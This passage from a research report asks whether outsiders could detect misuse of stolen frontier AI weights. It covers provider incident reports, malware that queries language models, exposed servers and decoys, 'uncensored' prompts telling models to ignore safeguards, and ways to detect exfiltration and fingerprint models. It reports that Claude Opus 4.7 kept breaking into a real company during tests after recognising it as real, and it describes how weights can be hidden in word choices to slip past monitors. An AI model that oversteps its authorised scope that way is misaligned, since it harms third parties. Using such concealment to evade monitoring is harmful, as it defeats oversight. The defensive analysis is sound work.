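OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests for similar incidents. The results were less encouraging about what victims can see without the developer. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

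Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Claude's instructions had described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests. In the exercises, Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine, and it sometimes looked on the real internet.

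One fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude's written reasoning showed Anthropic that the model eventually identified the company as real in all four runs and carried on. The company's own logs could have shown the break-in, but not that reasoning.

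In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation through a web application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real. Many ordinary attackers constantly scan the internet like this, so the scanning itself would probably not have attracted much attention.

In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI's automated security systems could recognise the package as dangerous without evidence that an AI model had written it, and they removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's scanner, which checks packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.

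Two organisations out of two is a tiny sample, and the attacks mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Organisations with such weaknesses are probably also worse at noticing intruders. Hugging Face had AI-assisted monitoring, and its attackers generated an enormous amount of conspicuous activity. The two sets of cases are therefore compatible, because a weaker organisation may completely miss a small attack even if a well-prepared one may catch a large one.

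Anthropic had also missed the break-ins, some of them for about three months. But it still had the transcripts, so it could search them once OpenAI's accident prompted it to. If the model had been stolen, nobody could have searched its transcripts without the thief's logs.

### The hotel Wi-Fi campaign

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, tried to hide from its victims. It took over WhatsApp accounts and turned off read receipts while it copied conversations, so that the owners wouldn't notice. Some of its malware also stopped security updates on the victim's computer, so even if a security company learned to recognise the malware, the computer wouldn't receive the new detection rules.

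The hotel part of the campaign shows how two companies can learn about the same operation from different evidence. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their DNS records, which direct devices to the server for a web address. This sent guests' traffic to the group's servers, which showed fake prompts designed to get them to install malware. The group could pick out Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers by combining this attack with guest information stolen from hotel management systems.

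Anthropic notes that Microsoft's July report, which called the campaign CaptiveCrunch, had already described how the attackers stole information and delivered malware. Investigators can find altered DNS records and infected phones without an AI provider's help.

Anthropic could describe the work behind the campaign. AI agents researched and registered web domains, set up the servers for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to improve the instructions for these routines. Claude also ran some commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic also learned from its records that one of the operators used the handle "JackPoterz".

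If new versions of the malware kept appearing soon after security products detected the old ones, an outside investigator might have suspected automation, though a large team of skilled programmers could produce the same pattern. Anthropic says an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run operations that until recently required many specialists.

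If one person used a stolen model to attack dozens of organisations, the victims might discover every break-in and security companies might connect them all, yet everyone could still attribute the campaign to a large government team. The public would then hear about the attacks without learning that one person could now carry them out, which is a serious problem for public warning.

### Signs of AI in the code

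Attackers sometimes leave clues in their code that they used AI. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals were planning to use a zero-day exploit, a program that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit targeted a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. It let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Google worked with the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

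The exploit was a Python script with many explanatory notes, detailed help menus and neat formatting of a kind that language models often produce. It also included a made-up severity score on the scale that security specialists use to rate flaws. A criminal writing a tool for private use would have little reason to invent such a score, but language models often make up details like this.

Google also considered the flaw itself, an exception the developer had written that made the software trust certain requests when it shouldn't have. Standard tools for finding flaws look for problems like crashes and dangerous handling of input, so they tend to miss mistakes in a program's logic. Language models are better at finding such mistakes because they can compare what the developer seems to have intended with what the code allows.

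Google said it had "high confidence" that the attacker had used an AI model both to help find the flaw and to turn it into an exploit. The evidence is better that a model wrote the exploit, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script, which would have left the same notes and invented score. The flaw was a logic mistake, which makes AI discovery more plausible, but people find such mistakes too.

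Google said it didn't believe the attacker had used its own model, Gemini, but it didn't name another. A company can check its own records for signs of a particular attack, but ruling out one model leaves all the others as possibilities, including any stolen ones.

Two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, contained similar clues. CANFAIL's code had comments explaining that whole blocks did nothing, probably because the attacker had asked a model for harmless filler to disguise the rest. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose. These clues indicate that AI wrote some of the code, but they don't show that AI carried out the attacks. They will also disappear if attackers tidy up their code.

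Malware that contacts a model while it is running can be much easier to trace. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET first identified, sends a description of the screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions about where to tap or swipe. The exact model name, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, is in the code, so anyone who can read the code can identify the model without Google's records.

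This works because PROMPTSPY uses a hosted model and has to name it correctly in its requests. Malware that used a stolen model would contact the thief's server, where the thief could give the model any name. An investigator might still conclude that the malware relied on AI, but would have little reason to believe the name.

### Establishing an attack, AI involvement and the model

Discovering an attack, showing that AI carried out much of it, and identifying the model are separate tasks. In these cases, the developer usually identified the model.

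| Case | Who discovered the attack or malware | Who established AI's role | Who identified the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with the help of Hugging Face's evidence |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic; PyPI had removed the malicious package | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Hotel Wi-Fi campaign | Microsoft had described it publicly by July | Anthropic described it in September | Anthropic |
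| Zero-day exploit | Google, possibly before criminals used it | Google, from the script and the type of flaw | Nobody publicly |
| PROMPTSPY | ESET | Analysts who examined the malware | The code names the model |

A victim who somehow proved that Claude had carried out an attack would still need to know where Claude had been running. If someone had stolen the model's weights, it could run on the thief's machines as well as its developer's, and its answers could look the same from both.

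The developer could help by searching its own records for the attack. If it found a matching account, the attacker probably used the hosted service. If it found nothing, the attacker might have used a stolen copy, but the records might also have passed their deletion date, or the attacker might have gone through a customer with zero data retention. The victim might also have identified the wrong model, especially if the real one was trained on Claude's answers.

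In the Hugging Face case, the two companies could match specific credentials. A developer whose stolen model was running elsewhere would have no credentials to match, though it might learn from the victim that someone was using abilities it had thought were unique to its model.

### Which harms somebody is placed to notice

The argument that no other observer can replace the developer's lost view of misuse is much stronger for some kinds of misuse than for others, depending largely on whether the operator has to interact with someone outside the operation.

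| Kind of harm | Who could notice without the developer | What they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | The victim, its suppliers, security companies | Quiet break-ins, how much AI did, which model |
| Fraud | People who lose money, banks, impersonated firms | Victims who never realise, the use of AI |
| Influence | Audiences, journalists, social media companies | Who is behind it, whether AI made it |
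| Surveillance | Sometimes the people under observation | Most analysis of data the operator already holds |
| Weapons research | Insiders, perhaps suppliers or intelligence services | Most work before a test or an attack |

Intrusion is the misuse most likely to be detected, especially when the attacker wants a ransom. Espionage is harder to notice, but the hotel campaign still came to light, and Hugging Face caught an attacker that had no ransom to demand. These cases suggest that outsiders would notice some of the hacking done with a stolen model, though they would probably misjudge what was behind it.

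People who lose money to fraud may complain, but a victim who thinks a fake companion is real may never do so. Banks and police can look for payments without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

An influence campaign has to reach an audience, so outsiders can often find its material. Google found videos from a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload that appeared to use AI copies of real journalists' voices. It could compare the videos with the originals to see how the campaign had changed their message, but it didn't identify the model that made the voices.

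Google saw several countries' propagandists use its AI to help write articles and produce other material, but it hadn't found that material in circulation. If they had used a stolen model, Google wouldn't have known about the material unless it turned up in public, and perhaps not even then.

Surveillance can be even harder to notice. GTG-20006 broke into camera streaming services to watch other people's live feeds, so the companies that run those services had some chance of detecting the break-in. A government that used a stolen model to search its own cameras wouldn't have to break into anything. Dissidents might suspect surveillance after an arrest, but they couldn't tell from the arrest how the police had found them.

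Weapons research gives outsiders the least evidence at the planning stage, as in the chikungunya case. Buying equipment or testing a weapon could attract attention later, but by then the user may already have received most of the model's help.

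## How misuse of open and leaked models has come to light

People who run open-weight or leaked models on their own machines are the closest observed parallel to someone using stolen frontier weights, because the developer can't see what they do. Investigators have found some of them anyway, often through a mistake that had little to do with the model.

### "Cyber special operations"

In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT account that it linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to help.

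At the end of the month the user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The user also wanted help editing reports on "cyber special operations", their name for a much larger programme to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. One report claimed that 300 operators worked on it in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports described over 100 tactics and thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on more than 300 foreign platforms. According to the user, operators had once posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that his or her public statements were illegal.

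The reports also mentioned using AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts. Most of this AI seems to have been open-weight models that the teams ran themselves. One monthly report said that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI learned of this only because the user pasted the reports into ChatGPT.

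OpenAI then looked for the operations on the open internet. The Takaichi report included a hashtag, roughly "right-wing symbiont" in Japanese, which OpenAI found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, attached to memes about her. The phrase is unusual enough that a coincidence is unlikely. Another prompt described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported that hoax in 2023. The user also mentioned fake dissidents on Bluesky, where OpenAI found five accounts impersonating Jie, all created on 5 December 2024.

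Outsiders had already seen pieces of the programme. In 2023, Meta had tied a related network of fake accounts to Chinese law enforcement, and by the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. But the posts gave nobody much reason to look further. OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The status reports revealed the staff, targets and planning behind the posts.

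The evidence about local models is the weakest part of the case. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the teams had used them. The posts it found didn't appear to come from its own models, but they could have come from a local model, another company's service or a person. Also, the reports were presumably meant for superiors, who may have liked to hear that their staff were using AI.

### Peer Review

A year earlier, in February 2025, OpenAI had reported a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that it called "Peer Review" because they promoted and reviewed surveillance tools. Some of them used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", which was supposed to read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and pick out calls for protests about human rights in China. The accounts claimed that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese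 embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI couldn't verify any of this.

The tool didn't seem to run on ChatGPT. Another account in the group asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code, which most often named llama3.1:8b, a small open-weight model from Meta. The code ran the model through Ollama, free software for running language models on your own hardware. OpenAI could therefore see which model the programmer had chosen, but not whether anyone had used the tool. It wrote that judging the impact would take information from others, including whoever operated the open-source models. Here, the operators were probably the people selling the tool or their customers.

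In both cases the operators had their own models but still used ChatGPT, presumably because it was better at the job. An 8-billion-parameter model can sort social media posts but is poor at debugging code.

Hackers give away other secrets in the same way. The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the encryption key and the web address from which the group controlled its malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group says this disclosure helped it disrupt the campaign.

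### Malware that calls an open-weight model

Investigators don't need a provider's records when the attacker's software contains the evidence. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware that it named LAMEHUG and that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that CERT-UA belongs to, says the malware arrived in emails to government bodies that seemed to come from a ministry. The sender had taken over someone's email account. CERT-UA began investigating on 10 July after people reported the emails, according to The Hacker News (2025), and linked the emails with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group run by the Russian special services.

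Google says its own discovery of the malware came in June and was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a real attack.

The program posed as an image generator. While the victim was using it, the program sent written requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, asking for commands that would gather information about the computer and copy documents. It then ran whatever commands the model returned. As with PROMPTSPY, the program contained both the model's name and the requests.

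PROMPTSTEAL is a poor example of self-hosting, though, because it reached the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, where a company could have recorded the requests or cut them off. The security company Cato Networks counted about 270 Hugging Face access tokens in use, and Google thinks the attackers had probably stolen their tokens. Cato also thought the group was still experimenting, because the code was simple and came in several versions. How much the attackers gained from it isn't publicly known.

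PromptLock came closer to private use, but it wasn't an attack. In August 2025 ESET (2025) reported finding the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands money). It had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files for security products to check. PromptLock used Ollama to run gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which wrote malicious scripts during the attack. ESET hadn't seen it used against anyone and suspected it was a demonstration or unfinished. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that the Bitcoin address in the prompt traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, which also suggests that PromptLock wasn't set up to collect ransoms.

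The samples came from New York University. Doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues had built the program to show that a language model could run a whole attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. They had uploaded it to VirusTotal while testing it, and ESET came across it. ESET could tell from the files which model the program used and what the program did, but not that academics had built it. ESET added a correction on 3 September.

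*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prototype carries only prompts, and a model writes new malicious code each time the program runs. Security products that look for known malicious code would have trouble detecting it. But defenders might look for the prompts, which have to be somewhere in the program, and for the program's connection to a model. An attacker would be unlikely to copy a file of many gigabytes onto each victim's computer, and Infosecurity Magazine instead describes a connection from the victim's network to a remote server that runs the model.

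Frontier weights take up terabytes, so malware that relied on a stolen frontier model would almost certainly need this kind of connection. The victim's network logs might then contain the server's address, or the address of a machine relaying the traffic. The attacker could avoid this by using the model only on their own hardware and sending the victim ordinary malware.

### Exposed servers and decoys

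Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and many people have done this, on purpose or by accident. *Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Many appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity.

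At least 201 of the servers, about one in 870, used a standard "uncensored" prompt with instructions for the model to ignore its safeguards. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could read only prompts that were publicly accessible. The count is also a poor measure of misuse, since a novelist might want an uncensored model and a fraudster could use an ordinary one. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the parent company of SentinelLABS, compared the situation to an iceberg and told Carrier Management (2026) that people were using this spare capacity for all kinds of things, "some of it legitimate, some obviously criminal".

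A scan that finds a suspicious server may not reveal who owns it. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the type of network for 16 to 19 per cent of the servers, depending on the method. The scan also missed everyone who kept Ollama's default setting, presumably including most people who want to hide what they are doing.

In the summer of 2026, a hacking agent connected to a decoy that Symantec had put online to look like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the agent sent the decoy its entire working prompt, as it would to a real model. The prompt contained instructions to find targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. The agent had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

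The attackers had in effect made Symantec their provider by using its decoy. They got free computing power and avoided needing an account that somebody could ban. But the decoy never carried out their instructions, so Symantec learned what they wanted to do but not whether they had succeeded elsewhere. The decoy also recorded more than 127,000 other requests, though most came from people scouting for open servers and configuration files or trying out stolen keys.

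Other companies saw similar activity. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys as the model for hacking or reverse-engineering tools. Sysdig (2026) observed an attacker running an automated hacking tool on exposed model capacity on 12 June. All these companies sell security products, and the cases are few, but the practice seems well established.

The same trap probably wouldn't catch someone with stolen frontier weights and the hardware to run them, because they would have no reason to borrow a stranger's server. The models on such servers would also be much worse than the stolen one. The most common models in the SentinelLABS scan had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most were compressed to fit on modest machines.

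### Abuse imagery made offline

Child-protection organisations have dealt with private use of AI models for years, because offenders can run image models at home. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of these and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download all the software they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect the activity.

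The foundation found these images because people shared them. The forum's members also discussed their methods, which is partly how outsiders know they were using open-weight models. Someone who made such images but did not share them would not have appeared in the study.

Offenders can also be exposed when they use another online service. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with producing thousands of images using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. They said he had sent some to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Instagram, which had no connection with the model, reported his account, and investigators then found the rest of the images on his laptop.

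### Three earlier leaks

Closed weights have also leaked. In October 2022 someone broke into the systems of NovelAI, an American company that sells AI writing and image generation, and its image model was soon on file-sharing networks. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Users noticed that it closely resembled models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model.

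The developers had no records of how people then used the models, but much of that use was public. Hobbyists blended the NovelAI model into other models for drawing anime, and programmers got the smaller LLaMA models working on laptops. Two American senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 about the danger of fraud, malware and harassment, though their letter mostly discussed potential harms. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of crimes committed with any of the three models.

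One of the more worrying uses of Llama, a military chatbot, came to light because its developers published a paper about it. Reuters reported in November 2024 that they were researchers with links to the Chinese army and had based the chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta had released later versions openly by then, so the chatbot may have had nothing to do with the leak.

All three leaks became known because someone made the files public. A spy agency that had copied the same weights would have kept it secret.

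### Would a thief leave the same traces?

People who ran their own models gave themselves away by making mistakes, by also using a hosted service, or by releasing something outside their own systems. Someone with a stolen frontier model could still do all three, but would have less need for a hosted service.

| Case | What gave it away | Would the user of a stolen frontier model leave the same trace? |
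|---|---|---|
| Cyber special operations | The user edited status reports with ChatGPT | Probably not, because the stolen model could edit them |
| Peer Review | A programmer debugged code with ChatGPT | Probably not, for the same reason |
| PROMPTSTEAL | People reported the emails, and the malware contained its prompts | Yes, if the attacker used similar malware, but the model's name could be false |
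| PromptLock | Its makers uploaded it to a public website | Only by mistake |
| Symantec's decoy | An agent sent its prompt to a stranger's server | Probably not, unless the thief was short of hardware |
| Abuse imagery | Offenders shared the images | Yes, if they shared them |
| The three leaks | Somebody posted the weights | Not if the thief wanted to keep them secret |

PROMPTSTEAL is the most encouraging case, because Ukrainian officials caught a state hacking group without help from the model's developer. The group had to email strangers, and some of them complained. OpenAI's two Chinese cases are less encouraging, because detection in both depended on people using ChatGPT when they had models of their own.

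The number of operators also affects how often the public hears of misuse. Suppose that anyone who misuses a self-hosted model has a 1 per cent chance of being exposed in a given year. If 1,000 people are doing it, the public can expect to hear of about ten cases, and may conclude that such people usually get caught. If only one group has a stolen frontier model and is equally careless, there is a 99 per cent chance that the public hears nothing about it that year. These figures are invented, but many people use open-weight models and very few are likely to have stolen frontier weights.

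Outsiders also know much more about what open-weight models can do. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes a project with the non-profit research group FAR.AI that tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found ways to defeat the safeguards of all of them. Defenders can download these models and study them in the same form criminals will use. Outsiders can test a closed model only through the developer's service, with its classifiers and account bans in place, and they can't test a stolen model at all if it is unreleased.

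The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. So defenders have usually had a few months to see a given hacking ability in hosted models before criminals can download a model that has it, and providers may already have published cases of its misuse. Someone who stole a current closed model would have its abilities without that delay.

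A more capable model could make an operation easier or harder to notice. A criminal who used one to attack ten times as many companies would give ten times as many security teams a chance to catch the attack. A spy could use the same model to break into one company more quietly. The known cases don't help much in judging which is more likely, because none of them involved a model as good as the best hosted ones.

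### The cases nobody found

The number of discoveries is not enough to estimate how common self-hosted misuse is or how good investigators are at finding it. Investigators who discovered ten operations might have found most of 12 or 1 per cent of 1,000.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and they get around it by catching fish twice. Suppose two security companies search for operations independently. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second company found a quarter of the first company's cases, so perhaps it finds a quarter of all cases, which would make the total about 60. In general, if the companies find *a* and *b* operations with *c* in common, the estimated total is

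$$N\approx\frac{ab}{c}$$

PROMPTSTEAL, which both CERT-UA and Google found, would count as an overlap. But the method assumes that every operation is equally easy to find and that investigators work independently. Google's report cites CERT-UA's, and security companies constantly share what they know. They also tend to catch the same easily detected attackers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. An operator who never contacts a hosted service or a victim has almost no chance of appearing on any investigator's list, so the estimate would miss that operator however many investigators took part.

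## Whether theft alarms, hardware or intelligence could reveal a stolen model in use

An operator who never contacts a hosted service or a victim still has to steal the weights from the developer and run them somewhere, usually with other people's help. Developers, chip makers and spies each have some chance of noticing, though they may not tell the public.

### Noticing that the weights have left

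The size of the weights gives the developer some protection. Sending a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. If the developer limits the connection to a megabit per second, it takes about three months, which gives staff much longer to notice unusual outgoing traffic. But a limit works only on the connections it covers, and an insider with access to the right machine may not need the network, because a terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

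Developers find it hardest to limit the servers that answer customers, because those servers must send out large amounts of text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a hacker who takes over such a server and hides the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The hacker can encode data in small choices between words that fit equally well, so customers would notice nothing odd.

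The defence works because the software derives a model's seemingly random choices from a starting number called a seed. A trusted second server can replay the same prompt with the same seed and check whether it gets the same tokens. If a hacker has been swapping words to carry data, some of the tokens will differ.

The outputs of uncompromised servers also differ sometimes, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen. A patient hacker can hide stolen data in these differences. Rinberg and colleagues estimated that, for a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, their check would lengthen the theft from roughly one day to more than 200. By then staff might have found the intruder, or the model might have lost much of its value. They tested the check on open-weight models with up to about 30 billion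 parameters, far smaller than frontier models.

Their check judges one token at a time, which causes trouble over long periods. Suppose it wrongly flags one honest token in 10,000. In 250 answers of 300 tokens each, there are 75,000 tokens, so an honest server would set off seven or eight false alarms. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried a version that raised the alarm at the first token it rated dangerous, a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had not specified. It went off on nearly every honest stream of answers, and it missed every attack by a hacker who couldn't see the seed. (Keri Warr of Anthropic worked on both papers, so the second is more of a repair than a rebuttal.)

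Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead add up weak evidence over many answers, rather like a gambler who keeps betting that the server is dishonest. The gambler starts with one unit of money. Let *q* be a cautious estimate of how often an honest answer contains a suspicious mismatch. After each answer, the method multiplies the gambler's money by

$$1+\lambda(A-q)$$

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* sets the size of the bet.

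With made-up values of 0.2 for *q* and 1 for *λ*, a suspicious answer multiplies the money by 1.8 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.8. If a fifth of the server's answers are suspicious even without a hacker, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler has no edge. The chance that the money ever reaches 200 units is then at most one in 200, however long the monitoring runs. If a hacker makes half the answers suspicious, the money typically passes 200 after about 30 answers. The real method runs seven such bets at once, for mismatches of different severity, and averages them. With an allowance for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, as long as the customers' prompts and the server's set-up stay the same.

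In simulations on four open-weight models, the method always caught the hacker who couldn't see the seed, usually within about 15 answers. A hacker who knew the seed was harder to catch because they swapped words only at near-ties, where honest servers also make mistakes. On one model, the method always caught this hacker when they leaked about 0.026 bits of stolen data per token, but on another it never did within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

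At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need more than 260 trillion tokens to smuggle out one terabyte. A thousand hijacked servers, each producing 10,000 tokens a second, would take about ten months to produce that many. But a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, and the right key might give the thief a faster way to get the weights.

Developers might be able to remove the noise instead of working around it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that models' outputs can be predicted exactly on several generations of Nvidia chips, given details such as how many requests the server was handling together. If this works on a busy commercial service, a single mismatch between the predicted and actual outputs would be suspicious.

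Providers also have an everyday reason to run such checks. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related method that can detect bugs, or detect within 300 tokens that a server is running a heavily compressed version of the model.

All these methods monitor the answers leaving a server, so they wouldn't catch a thief who copied a backup or broke into a development machine. Somebody also has to act on an alarm, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert in June 2026. Even when an alarm works and people respond, the developer learns that its weights were stolen but not what the thief is doing with them.

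### Who has to report a theft

A developer that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could alarm customers and investors or compromise the investigation. Whether anyone else learns of the theft may therefore depend on whether the law requires the developer to report it.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". These include the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

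Injury is a strange trigger for reporting weight theft, because copying a file injures nobody. Any injury would come later, from what the thief did with the model. If somebody used a stolen model to plan a fatal attack, the developer would have to report the theft only after discovering the connection, which it could hardly do without the thief's records. SB 53 also has a 24-hour deadline for cases of imminent danger, but it applies only to incidents that already count as critical.

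The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 had a better rule for reporting stolen weights. Developers had to report a theft if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced this rule with California's wording about death or injury. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline doesn't help much if they don't have to report the theft at all.

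The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much better on this point. It is a voluntary way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that this would mean between 5 and 15 companies. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text, lists the removal of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach in its own right. A company has five days to report one to the EU's AI Office, and a reasonable suspicion is enough. (The wording is awkward, because it refers to breaches that the "involvement" of the model led to, which might seem to exclude an ordinary burglary. But the glossary covers access to the weights by any unauthorised actor, so a theft by human hackers very probably counts.)

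| Rule | When a developer must report stolen weights | Who receives the report | Normal deadline | What gets published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised yearly totals from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 version | If the theft is evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Attorney General and state homeland security division | 72 hours | No longer applies |
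| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | If the theft results in death or bodily injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly totals from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | When the company knows of the theft or reasonably suspects it | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | 5 days | No duty to publish incident reports |

California and New York both exempt the individual reports from public-records laws. Their yearly summaries must also omit anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity or national security, and a foreign government's theft of a frontier model could easily be left out on both grounds. The EU's AI Office would be the regulator most likely to hear about a theft, but the code provides for no such yearly summary, and the office must keep what companies send it confidential.

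After a theft, a company that follows the code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. It must also look for serious incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and research papers. So at least one regulator might be able to connect a known theft to a strange attack elsewhere.

SB 53 could also help indirectly, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. A company that knew its weights had been stolen would take a legal risk if it kept publishing assurances that the weights were secure, though it could probably still say nothing about the theft.

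### Recognising the model from its answers

Investigators who can query a suspicious model have a reasonable chance of identifying it. They can send it a large set of prompts and compare its answers statistically with those of a known model. Researchers developed these tests to check whether companies were serving the models they advertised, but the tests should also work on a service that a thief runs.

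A developer can prepare to identify a stolen model by training it to give odd answers to a few secret questions. If the developer plants five, and an unrelated model would give each odd answer by chance once in a hundred tries, the chance that it gives all five is one in ten billion. Further training could erase the planted answers, though a thief who doesn't know the questions can't easily check whether it has.

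Watermarks are patterns in the text a model generates. Many watermarking schemes create them by nudging the random choice of each word, which is made by software separate from the weights. A thief who runs the weights with different software therefore gets text without the watermark. Developers can try to train a watermark into the weights so that it is copied along with them, but further training may weaken it.

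Watermarks also need enough text. Rinberg and colleagues write that even the densest schemes designed to survive editing carry only about one bit per block of text, and that each block must contain roughly 128 bits of unpredictability. A block of ordinary prose might therefore need a hundred words. A command to list the files on a computer is almost entirely predictable, because there are only a few sensible ways to write it. So a company that finds a few hundred such commands in its logs after a break-in probably can't recover a watermark from them.

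Distillation makes a match harder to interpret, because a model trained on Claude's answers may resemble Claude without containing its weights. Answers secretly planted in Claude would be better evidence than a general resemblance, but another model could learn even those if the questions happened to come up during distillation.

Anyone who can use the model, including customers, academics and journalists, can run these tests and publish the results without a regulator's permission. Ordinary users spotted the leaked Mistral model "Miqu", but only because somebody had posted the file. If a government ran a stolen model inside a weapons laboratory, outsiders couldn't test the model's answers because they wouldn't see them.

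### How much hardware a stolen model needs

Makers of leading closed models mostly don't publish the models' sizes, so this estimate uses an open model instead. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they take up 1.05 terabytes. A common type of AI server has eight accelerators, the chips that run the model. With 192 gigabytes of memory on each, the server has 1,536 gigabytes in total, so the model fits on one server with 486 gigabytes to spare.

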